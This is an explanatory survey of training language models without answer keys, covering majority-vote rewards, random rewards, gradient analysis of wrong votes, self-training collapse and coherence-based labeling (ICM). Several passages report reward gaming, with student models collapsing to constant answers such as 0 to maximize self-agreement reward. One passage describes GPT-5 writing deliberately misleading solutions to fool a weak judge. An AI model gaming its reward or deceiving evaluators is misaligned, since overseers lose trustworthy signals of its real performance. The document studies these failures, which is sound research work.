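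| Hexagon | 9 (correct) | 10 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Hexagon | 18 | 4 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Hexagon | 15 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Planet | Mercury | 10 | +0.77 | −0.67 |
| Planet | Jupiter (correct) | 5 | −1.29 | +1.48 |
| Planet | Saturn | 1 | −1.29 | −0.67 |

For the hexagon question, the vote works as well as an answer key, but for the planet question it makes the student more likely to answer Mercury and less likely to answer Jupiter. The vote is 10 to 6 both times, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the counts alone.

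A wrong vote does less harm when the student's errors are scattered. If 4 of 16 attempts at a hard problem end in the same wrong number and the other 12 each end in a different wrong number, the vote wrongly rewards the 4 but correctly gives the other 12 a reward of 0.

A student trained only on the planet question would end up always answering Mercury. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the student's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

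### Two ways to train on votes

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), or ScPO, turns votes into preference pairs. It pairs an attempt that ends in the most common answer with one that ends in the least common answer, and trains the student with a version of the DPO loss. If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for an answer and $k$ is the number of attempts, each pair has the weight

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

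With 16 attempts, a pair with 10 votes against 1 has a weight of 0.56, one with 6 votes against 5 has a weight of 0.06, and a tie has no effect. The student's attempts agreed more after each round of training. The paper suggests three reasons: the student became more accurate, preference training made its answers less varied, and single attempts came to resemble the vote. Only the first means that the student gets more answers right, so the increase in agreement isn't evidence that accuracy improved.

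In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used votes for reinforcement learning. The student trains on a test's questions, without the answers, before taking the test. For each question, the student makes 64 attempts, and the most common answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the student on 32 of those attempts. The student produces new labels as it trains, so the labels can improve along with it.

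The table shows the accuracy of a single attempt before and after training, with separate training for each test:

| Student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% → 83.4% | 12.9% → 40.2% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% → 63.7% | 4.6% → 10.0% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% → 89.3% | 26.9% → 46.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were much smaller on GPQA, the graduate science test, which fits the earlier finding that models often agree on a wrong answer there. Training on one test also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the others, so the model wasn't only learning answers to the questions it trained on.

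The vote became more accurate too. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the majority vote over 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 before training and 85.2% after. If the model had only learned to give its original majority answer every time, its accuracy would have stopped at 66.4%.

### Random rewards can raise accuracy too

The votes may not have caused the large gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made in the TTRL experiments. Shao and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that the same model also improves when its rewards are random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. The model also improved with rewards for correct formatting alone, and even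 with rewards for wrong answers.

This is surprising because right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn a random reward, so on average the student should learn nothing from them. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. One is that GRPO limits how much a single update can change a word's probability, which favors habits the student already has. In Qwen's case, the useful habit is reasoning in the style of computer code.

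Another explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards makes the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. Other researchers argue that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

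The wording of the prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports giving OLMo-2, an open model, random rewards for its responses to strings of random text. The results differed greatly depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behavior by itself, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

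A large gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that its labels were informative. The 15.1-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence, because random rewards helped Llama models little or made them worse. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are too recent for the model to have memorized.

The best check is to repeat the training with the votes removed and everything else unchanged. Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, did this with a model that solves mazes by generating a video of a route. They fine-tuned it on its own attempts, which they selected in three ways:

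| Attempts used for fine-tuning | Valid routes |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 72.0% |
| Chosen at random | 72.7% |
| Chosen by vote | 84.0% |
| Chosen by checking the route | 84.7% |

Training on random attempts did almost nothing, so nearly all of the improvement came from the votes.

### How a wrong vote can be harmless

Even when the votes are informative, it is hard to see how the student could become more accurate than its own majority vote. A vote on one question depends only on the student's own probabilities, so it adds no knowledge of what is correct. Sharpening alone makes the majority answer more likely, so it would never correct a wrong majority.

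Wilson and colleagues found that training on majority votes turns some wrong majority answers into right ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%. Chance differences between two sets of attempts would correct only about 7%, so the model must have learned something from other questions that helped it with these.

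Their explanation starts from the fact that each update combines many questions. For each question, training computes a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to make the rewarded answers more probable. It then adds the gradients for a batch of questions, 256 in this experiment, and applies the total to the parameters, which the student uses for every question.

A question's own label has little effect on the student's answer to it. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, each question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the student's answers to that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. The harm from wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors add up across many questions.

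### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that the true answers would produce for a batch, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update that the votes produce from the same attempts. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the correct update lost by using the votes. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is a vector perpendicular to the correct update. Shrinkage does little harm because it acts much like a smaller step size, but misdirection changes what the student learns.

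Random mistakes cause only shrinkage on average. Suppose noise flips each reward $r$, which is either 0 or 1, with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

The final $\varepsilon$ is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. In the simple version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$. It keeps the right direction but shrinks to 80% of its full size when 10% of the rewards are flipped, to 40% when 30% are flipped, and to zero when half are flipped. The confidence weights of Afzali and colleagues follow the same arithmetic, since they estimate this net effect separately for each preference pair.

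Each wrong vote favors a particular wrong answer, so wrong votes aren't random flips. Their effect depends on how similar the errors are across questions. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, and four times as many errors produce a total about twice as large. Errors that share a direction, which Wilson and colleagues call coherent, add up in full, so four times as many produce a total four times as large.

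They make this precise for a batch of $B$ questions, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority. Let $s_e$ be the typical length of the misdirected part of one question's gradient, and $\rho_e$ the average alignment of those parts between questions. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Let $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ be the same quantities for the gradients from true answers. The size of the misdirection relative to the correct update, $R_\perp$, is then given by

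$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

For example, suppose the majority answer is wrong on 30% of 256 questions, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are equal, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, the misdirection is about 21% as large as the correct update, and it falls to about 2% with 100 times as many questions. If the errors are as closely aligned with each other as the correct gradients are, the misdirection is 35% as large with 256 questions and never falls below 30%, however large the batch.

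### What the gradients show

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by computing the gradients that votes and true answers would give for the same attempts. They compared directions with the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half and used the agreement between two true-answer updates as the benchmark. The last column estimates what the cosine between votes and true answers would be with an unlimited number of questions:

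| Model | True answers vs. true answers | Votes vs. true answers | Estimate without sampling noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

A real cosine can't exceed 1, so the estimates slightly above it reflect sampling error. On every model, the gradients from voting pointed in the same direction as those from true answers, as far as the data can show. This happened for the reason the theory requires, which is that gradients from true answers align across questions while the errors from voting barely do. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients from true answers had an average alignment of 0.022 between questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 between questions where it was wrong.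 The errors from voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as a random reward.

This evidence compares the direction of the updates instead of the student's later test scores, so it avoids the problem with *Spurious Rewards*. With a random reward, the cosine similarity was near zero at every batch size.

The comparison leaves out questions on which the student's attempts were all right or all wrong, because the true answers produce no update there. Votes can still produce one when the wrong answers differ, by favoring the most common. These questions made up 92 of the 256 in one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. Including them left the noise-corrected cosine at about 1 but raised the misdirection in that batch from 43% to 75% of the size of the correct update. A student that fails most of its questions would need larger batches for the errors to cancel.

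The clearest test changed the pattern of errors while keeping their number the same. Wilson and colleagues started from the true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them. In one version they chose the labels at random. In the other they followed a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table gives the noise-corrected cosine with the correct update:

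| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The random flips didn't change the direction of the update. With the length rule, a 20% error rate destroyed most of the signal, and a 30% rate would have moved the student slightly away from the correct update. The length rule's flips trained the student to prefer short answers, and this effect was the same on every question.

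A labeler's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do. A labeler that is wrong 30% of the time for unrelated reasons can train a model better than one that is wrong 10% of the time because it favors short answers. In the same test, an off-the-shelf reward model came close to the correct direction, with a cosine of 0.98, but was measurably worse than voting. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's general preferences, such as favoring confident answers.

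### True answers still work better

Training on majority votes gives a different result from training on true answers, which suggests that the two don't push the model in quite the same direction. After 20 steps, voting had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's single attempts on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. But the accuracy of its 64-attempt vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Voting mostly taught the model to reach its majority answer more reliably, while true answers also improved the majority answer itself.

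Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, even though larger batches cancel more of the misdirection. Part of the cause may be that the errors in successive updates were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Small errors that repeat can build up over a long run. Wilson and colleagues don't claim that this explains the whole difference, and they trained only one model, for 26 steps.

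In longer training, the gap can be much larger. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model solved 22.1% of them after training on votes and 62.7% after training on the true answers. The second figure overstates the advantage, because a model trained on the answers to a test can memorize them. But the votes clearly stopped helping after about 125 steps, when accuracy leveled off. By then the model's attempts already agreed almost completely. With so few problems, the model also trains on the same wrong majority answers repeatedly, which is one of the conditions under which Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail.

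### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer with voting as the reward and saw accuracy rise and then collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of math problems, with 32 attempts per question, and tested it on competitions not included in those collections. Accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of the collections, rewarding answers that matched the vote worked about as well as rewarding correct answers.

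On the third collection, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the student's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply. As it fell, the majority-vote reward jumped and the student's word probabilities moved far from those of the original model. The student had begun to respond to every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. The same thing happened on one of the other collections when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

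A student that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so every attempt earns the maximum reward of 1. GRPO then can't correct this behavior, because identical rewards produce no update.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a stranger version of the same failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, and voting helped at first, but performance collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the student was ending its answers with 0, regardless of the question. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The student could still solve the problems, but it had learned in training that answering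 0 earned more reward.

These collapses fit the distinction between unrelated and coherent errors. At first, the student's wrong answers differ from question to question, and their effects mostly cancel. But if the student happens to be rewarded for answering 0 on a few questions and becomes slightly more likely to give that answer elsewhere, 0 will get more votes and more updates will push the student toward it. Wilson and colleagues' measurements don't cover a collapse, so they don't show whether collapses begin this way.

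### Which students can learn from votes

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics improved reliably with voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct earned rising rewards on math problems while its test performance declined. The researchers had another model check whether each trained model's reasoning supported its final answer. On math problems, Llama's reasoning often didn't, even when the answer was right. They concluded that Llama was memorizing answers instead of learning how to find them.

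To test this, they fine-tuned the basic version of the same Llama model on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Voting then led to modest gains. The gains were much larger when they first trained the model on 52 billion words and word fragments of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. A model may therefore need a lot of outside training before it can learn from its own votes.

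Rahman and colleagues also studied confident wrong answers directly by replacing some of the true labels with the student's most common wrong answer, which is the label a wrong vote would tend to produce. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most students did almost as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved on math and science with 70% replaced, but Llama got worse on those subjects when 50% or more were replaced, as did Qwen on graph puzzles.

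The tolerance for 30% wrong labels supports the idea that errors specific to each question do limited harm. Voting may still be unsafe at the same error rate, because these labels were fixed during training and the student couldn't increase its reward by making its answers agree. The students also had different limits, so the pattern of errors isn't the only thing that matters.

Widely shared misconceptions are a harder case. A student that confuses the length of a planet's day with the length of its year will get many astronomy questions wrong in the same way. Voting on those questions would reinforce the confusion, and adding more such questions to the batch wouldn't cancel it. Most experiments on voting used mathematics, where wrong answers are more varied, so their success may not carry over to questions of fact.

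### Safeguards

The simplest protection against collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the version of the student that scored highest. This works, but it requires some known answers and doesn't make the votes more accurate.

Fixing the labels before training removes the incentive that leads to collapse, because the student can't raise its reward by changing the majority answer. Ni and colleagues used fixed targets because they worried that their video model would learn to produce consistent but empty results. After a first round of fine-tuning, the model drew a valid route through 66.1% of the mazes in a larger test. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95.6% with the model's own fixed votes as targets, and to 98.9% with a reward for truly valid routes.

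Fixed labels can't improve with the student. When Wilson and colleagues labeled a partly trained student's attempts with the original model's votes, the labels were almost as accurate as those from current votes, with the majority right on 33% of questions instead of 35%. Yet they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. Because old labels are safer from manipulation, it might make sense to renew them occasionally rather than continuously.

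*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to compare pairs of answers, using labels that combine the judge's current votes with its labels from earlier rounds. If the current votes average −0.2, slightly favoring the first answer, and the earlier labels average +0.5, favoring the second, the sum is +0.3 and the new label favors the second answer. If the two cancel exactly, the pair gets no label. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, this method raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% for plain voting and 72.5% for human labels.

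Another option is to discard close votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that weak majorities amplify noise, so its method rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and separately penalizes answers that are probably wrong. With a 90% threshold, Mercury would earn no reward for 10 votes out of 16. But a student that answered Mercury 15 times out of 16 would still be rewarded, so the filter doesn't remove mistakes that the student makes consistently.

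How well a filter works depends on whether wrong attempts agree with one another. Ni and colleagues asked their video model to mark a certain object in a picture, or to leave the picture unchanged if the object wasn't there. When the object was absent, a single attempt correctly left the picture unchanged only 0.6% of the time, but each attempt marked a different place. The researchers then accepted a mark only if at least nine of ten attempts agreed on it, which gave the right result for 99.3% of these pictures. The filter did much worse when the model had to color in an object that a sentence described. Even among the points that all ten attempts colored, only 64.6% belonged to the object.

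A filter also discards the information in the rest of the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a correct answer with the second-most votes gets the same zero reward as a nonsensical one. With few attempts, a narrow majority may also be due to luck. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when majority-vote labels can be trusted.

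Other methods try to keep the attempts from becoming too similar. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the student has almost stopped giving different answers, and use the student's confidence to improve the vote. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over three math tests from 51.6% to 53.8%. Accuracy with true answers was 78.7%, so most of the gap remained.

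*Co-rewarding* (2025) asks each question in two wordings and uses the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. In its experiments, the accuracy of these labels stayed stable during training, while that of ordinary majority votes fell sharply. The method should reduce errors that depend on wording, but a student that has wrongly learned that Mercury has the shortest day will probably answer Mercury to both versions. Comparing its answers to different but logically related questions might expose more of these errors.

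Outside evidence can overturn a popular wrong answer even if the student is still confident in it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such an answer's vote share can grow from round to round, and uses tools to check the attempts before the vote. Suppose that in 10 of 16 attempts at the hexagon question, the student fails to halve the total and answers 18, while in 5 it correctly answers 9. If a short program confirms those 5, and confirmed attempts count three times, 9 wins by 15 votes to 10. A calculation like this can't settle which planet has the shortest day, so the student would need to consult a reliable source for that question.

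## What checks for contradiction can and cannot catch

A majority vote checks only whether a student repeats its answer, so it rewards a student that always wrongly names Mercury as the planet with the shortest day. A contradiction check compares answers to different questions that have to be consistent with each other. If the same student also says that Jupiter rotates faster than Mercury, we can tell that at least one of its answers is wrong without looking up either planet.

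Some models repeat their errors more consistently than others. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam five times, with a misleading passage added to some of the tasks. Models without a reasoning mode tended to give the same wrong answer each time, while models that reason by default changed their answers more often.

Even an accurate model can contradict itself often enough for a consistency check to find errors. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but its answers stayed consistent across reformulations, such as double negations, only 60.3% of the time. Turning on its reasoning mode raised consistency to 85.4%.

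### Finding errors without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for decisions that people can't grade. In the paper's tests, a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Each contradiction proves that the model made a mistake but doesn't show which decision was wrong.

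Gorbett and colleagues use the simplest version, a pair of claims of which exactly one is true. A model judges each claim separately, so there are four possible outcomes:

| "61 is smaller than 72" | "61 is larger than 72" | Verdicts | Visible without labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts | Rejects | Both right | No contradiction |
| Accepts | Accepts | One wrong | Contradiction |
| Rejects | Rejects | One wrong | Contradiction |
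| Rejects | Accepts | Both wrong | No contradiction |

In the worst outcome, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip, the model accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite. Someone who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish this from the best outcome, because in both cases the model accepts one claim and rejects the other. A student model that confuses the length of a day with the length of a year will often produce flips. It will accept that Mercury has a shorter day than Jupiter and reject the reverse, although Mercury's day is longer.

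### A lower bound on shared mistakes

The same pairs can reveal some of the false claims that two models both accept. If both models accept both claims of a pair, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor. Writing $A_i$ for the event that model $i$ accepts both claims, and $FA$ for the rate of false agreement,

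$$CF = P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2) \le FA$$

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. We can detect these 6 shared errors without labels, so we know that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, though it is actually 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim. If both do, the check finds no contradiction. If only one does, the other model contradicts itself, but this doesn't show that the first model is wrong.

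Further analysis of the same verdicts cannot uncover those 4 errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove this by imagining the true and false claims in a pair swapped. A shared flip then becomes a correct agreement, although neither model's verdicts have changed. Without labels, the only upper limit on false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is far too high to be useful. For the models' own answers, the median of this rate was 71–94%, depending on the dataset, while median false agreement was 2–33%.

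The share of false agreement that the floor revealed varied greatly. The table gives it for four kinds of claims and several ways of obtaining a verdict, including probes of the models' internal activations:

| Source of the verdicts | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Inference between texts | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models' own answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
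| Own answers, bias toward "yes" removed | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes trained on one claim of each pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The high numbers in the top row come partly from models that accept claims too readily, since a model that accepts nearly everything will often accept both claims. Gorbett and colleagues removed this bias by making the models accept only as many claims as the probes did.

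A probe trained on both claims in a pair learns to give them opposite verdicts. On questions about a passage, the floor then captured only 5% of the false agreement, while 73% of the false agreement came from pairs in which both probes called the true claim false and the false claim true. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the floor approaches zero for any model trained to answer such pairs consistently, even if it shares many errors with another model. A low floor can therefore mean either that two models rarely make the same mistakes or that they make them without contradicting themselves.

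This matters because developers may start training for consistency on purpose. *Position* (2026) argues for optimizing language models directly for how well their answers to related inputs fit together. Such training could correct some errors, but nearly all the remaining errors would be flips, and the check would no longer be much help in estimating how many there were.

A check can still clean up training data. If the two models in the example are right on the other 90 pairs, discarding the 6 contradictory ones leaves 4 wrong labels among 94. The pairs have to be well formed, though. If someone writes a pair in which both claims are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

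### Choosing labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used coherence to produce the labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabeled claims. It searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model, then trains the model on those labels.

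The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each claim $x_i$, the method hides the label $y_i$, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and measures how probable the model finds the hidden label. For a labeled set $D$, the sum is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \text{ without } (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

On its own, this can reward labeling every claim as true, because each label is then easy to predict from the others. The full score therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

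$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The constant $\alpha$ was between 20 and 50. The rules for what counts as a contradiction are simple. For example, two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

An example from Wen and colleagues shows what each part contributes. It has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false, and the rules against contradiction leave four. Two of the four are mixed, approving of honesty and cheating or of lying and correct code. The other two each follow a single idea, with one approving of honesty and correct code and the other of lying and cheating. The correct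 one scores higher only because the model has already learned what "harmless" means.

Trying every labeling of a few thousand claims is impossible, so the search improves one labeling step by step:

1. It gives eight claims random labels.
2. It picks another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable given the rest. It can also return to a claim and change its label.
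3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations for those two claims and takes the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. $T$ falls from 10 to about 1.3 over the first 1,000 steps, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 falls from 61% to 2%.

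Wen and colleagues compared Llama models that had learned from different labels:

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this math solution correct? | 78.1% (correct answers) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct answers) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (correct answers) | 77.0% | 79.7% |
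| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The model's own labels did nearly as well as correct ones and better than labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model. This could matter for strong models on tasks that people do poorly. In the blog task, people guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so their labels would have hidden most of what the model could do.

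The researchers also had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons using a version of ICM. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant's responses scored about as well as those of an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. However, the scores came from another reward model, not from people.

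### How much of the gain comes from coherence

These results look less remarkable next to simpler methods. In the 2026 follow-up *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave a pretrained model a few examples with random labels. This closed 53–93% of the performance gap between showing it no examples and showing it many correctly labeled ones. The examples make the task and the answer format clear, even though their random labels contain no information about the right answers.

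Two further steps closed 83–100% of the gap. The model reused its own predictions as examples for the next round, and the researchers removed contradictions between rounds. This procedure doesn't maximize mutual predictability directly, though reusing predictions may increase it. It is also much faster, labeling 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

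Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and original settings, the accuracy of its labels for helpful and harmless responses rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, a user would not know when to stop the search.

The TruthfulQA result has a different problem, because the consistency rule used the answer key. Four of the candidate answers to one question name London, Rome, Moscow or Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city without a national government. All four are wrong, and the rule forces them to have the same label. A model that knows London has a national government therefore also labels the Saint Petersburg answer correctly, even if it knows nothing about that city. A rule based on logic alone would require only that at most one of the four be labeled true.

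The simpler unsupervised methods also stopped keeping up when there was more data. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points, while these methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near-random accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while the model's own labels only bring out what it already knows.

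Coherence still seems to help in a way that accuracy alone doesn't. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was right on 71.7% of new questions, compared with 71.2% when the labels came from the surveys themselves. When the researchers scrambled the ICM labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, the model's accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points, to its level with no examples.

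This is compatible with the finding of Wilson and colleagues that errors with a common direction do more harm than scattered ones. A prompt contains far fewer examples than a training run, so scattered errors have less chance to cancel and can hide the pattern the model is supposed to follow. The coherent labels also expressed roughly the right pattern. A model would probably learn a wrong pattern just as efficiently from labels that expressed it coherently.

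The method's success depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Examples labeled by ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they worsened predictions for Brazil. They also lowered the performance of OLMo-3-7B, a smaller model, on three of four datasets.

### Why the right labels have to be the most natural ones

Suppose the correct labeling $D^*$ and a wrong one $D'$ are both free of contradictions. The penalty is then zero for both, and the search prefers the correct labels only if

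$$\mathcal{P}(D^*) > \mathcal{P}(D')$$

Reversing every label in a set of pairs of opposite claims creates no contradictions, so logic alone can't rule out the reversed labeling. Coherence is therefore evidence of truth only if every wrong but coherent labeling is less natural to the model than the right one.

A small preference on each claim is enough to decide the result. For example, suppose there are 100 claims comparing the lengths of planets' days, with one labeling that is correct and another that follows the lengths of their years. If the model gives each label a probability of 95% under the correct labeling and 90% under the other, the product of the probabilities is over 200 times as large for the correct one. If the model has confused days with years, the probabilities could be reversed, and the product would be larger for the wrong labeling by the same factor.

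*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument for expecting coherence to favor the truth. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model, an objective closely related to mutual predictability. In one of its examples, mayonnaise is the favorite sauce for burgers 30% of the time and for fries 30% of the time, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular, at 35%. But the people who like mayonnaise on one also like it on the other, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, with a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup.

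On this account, the apparently missing supervision comes from the pretraining data. Qiu and colleagues prove that their accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the right answers. They note that this result concerns a worst-case lower bound and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of choosing labels.

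They also address the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. They reply that a pretrained model has seen a vast number of facts that conflict with the theory, so the theory gets a low score. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

One experiment suggests that coherence could help a weak judge. For groups of related math problems, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the misleading solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the misleading ones did, so a score based on this effect favored the honest solutions. GPT-5 wrote the misleading solutions on request, and a model trained to fool this score might do better.

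However, pretraining doesn't always make the truth more natural. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability the model gave the correct solution with the probability it gave all the wrong ones that the same kind of error could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%.

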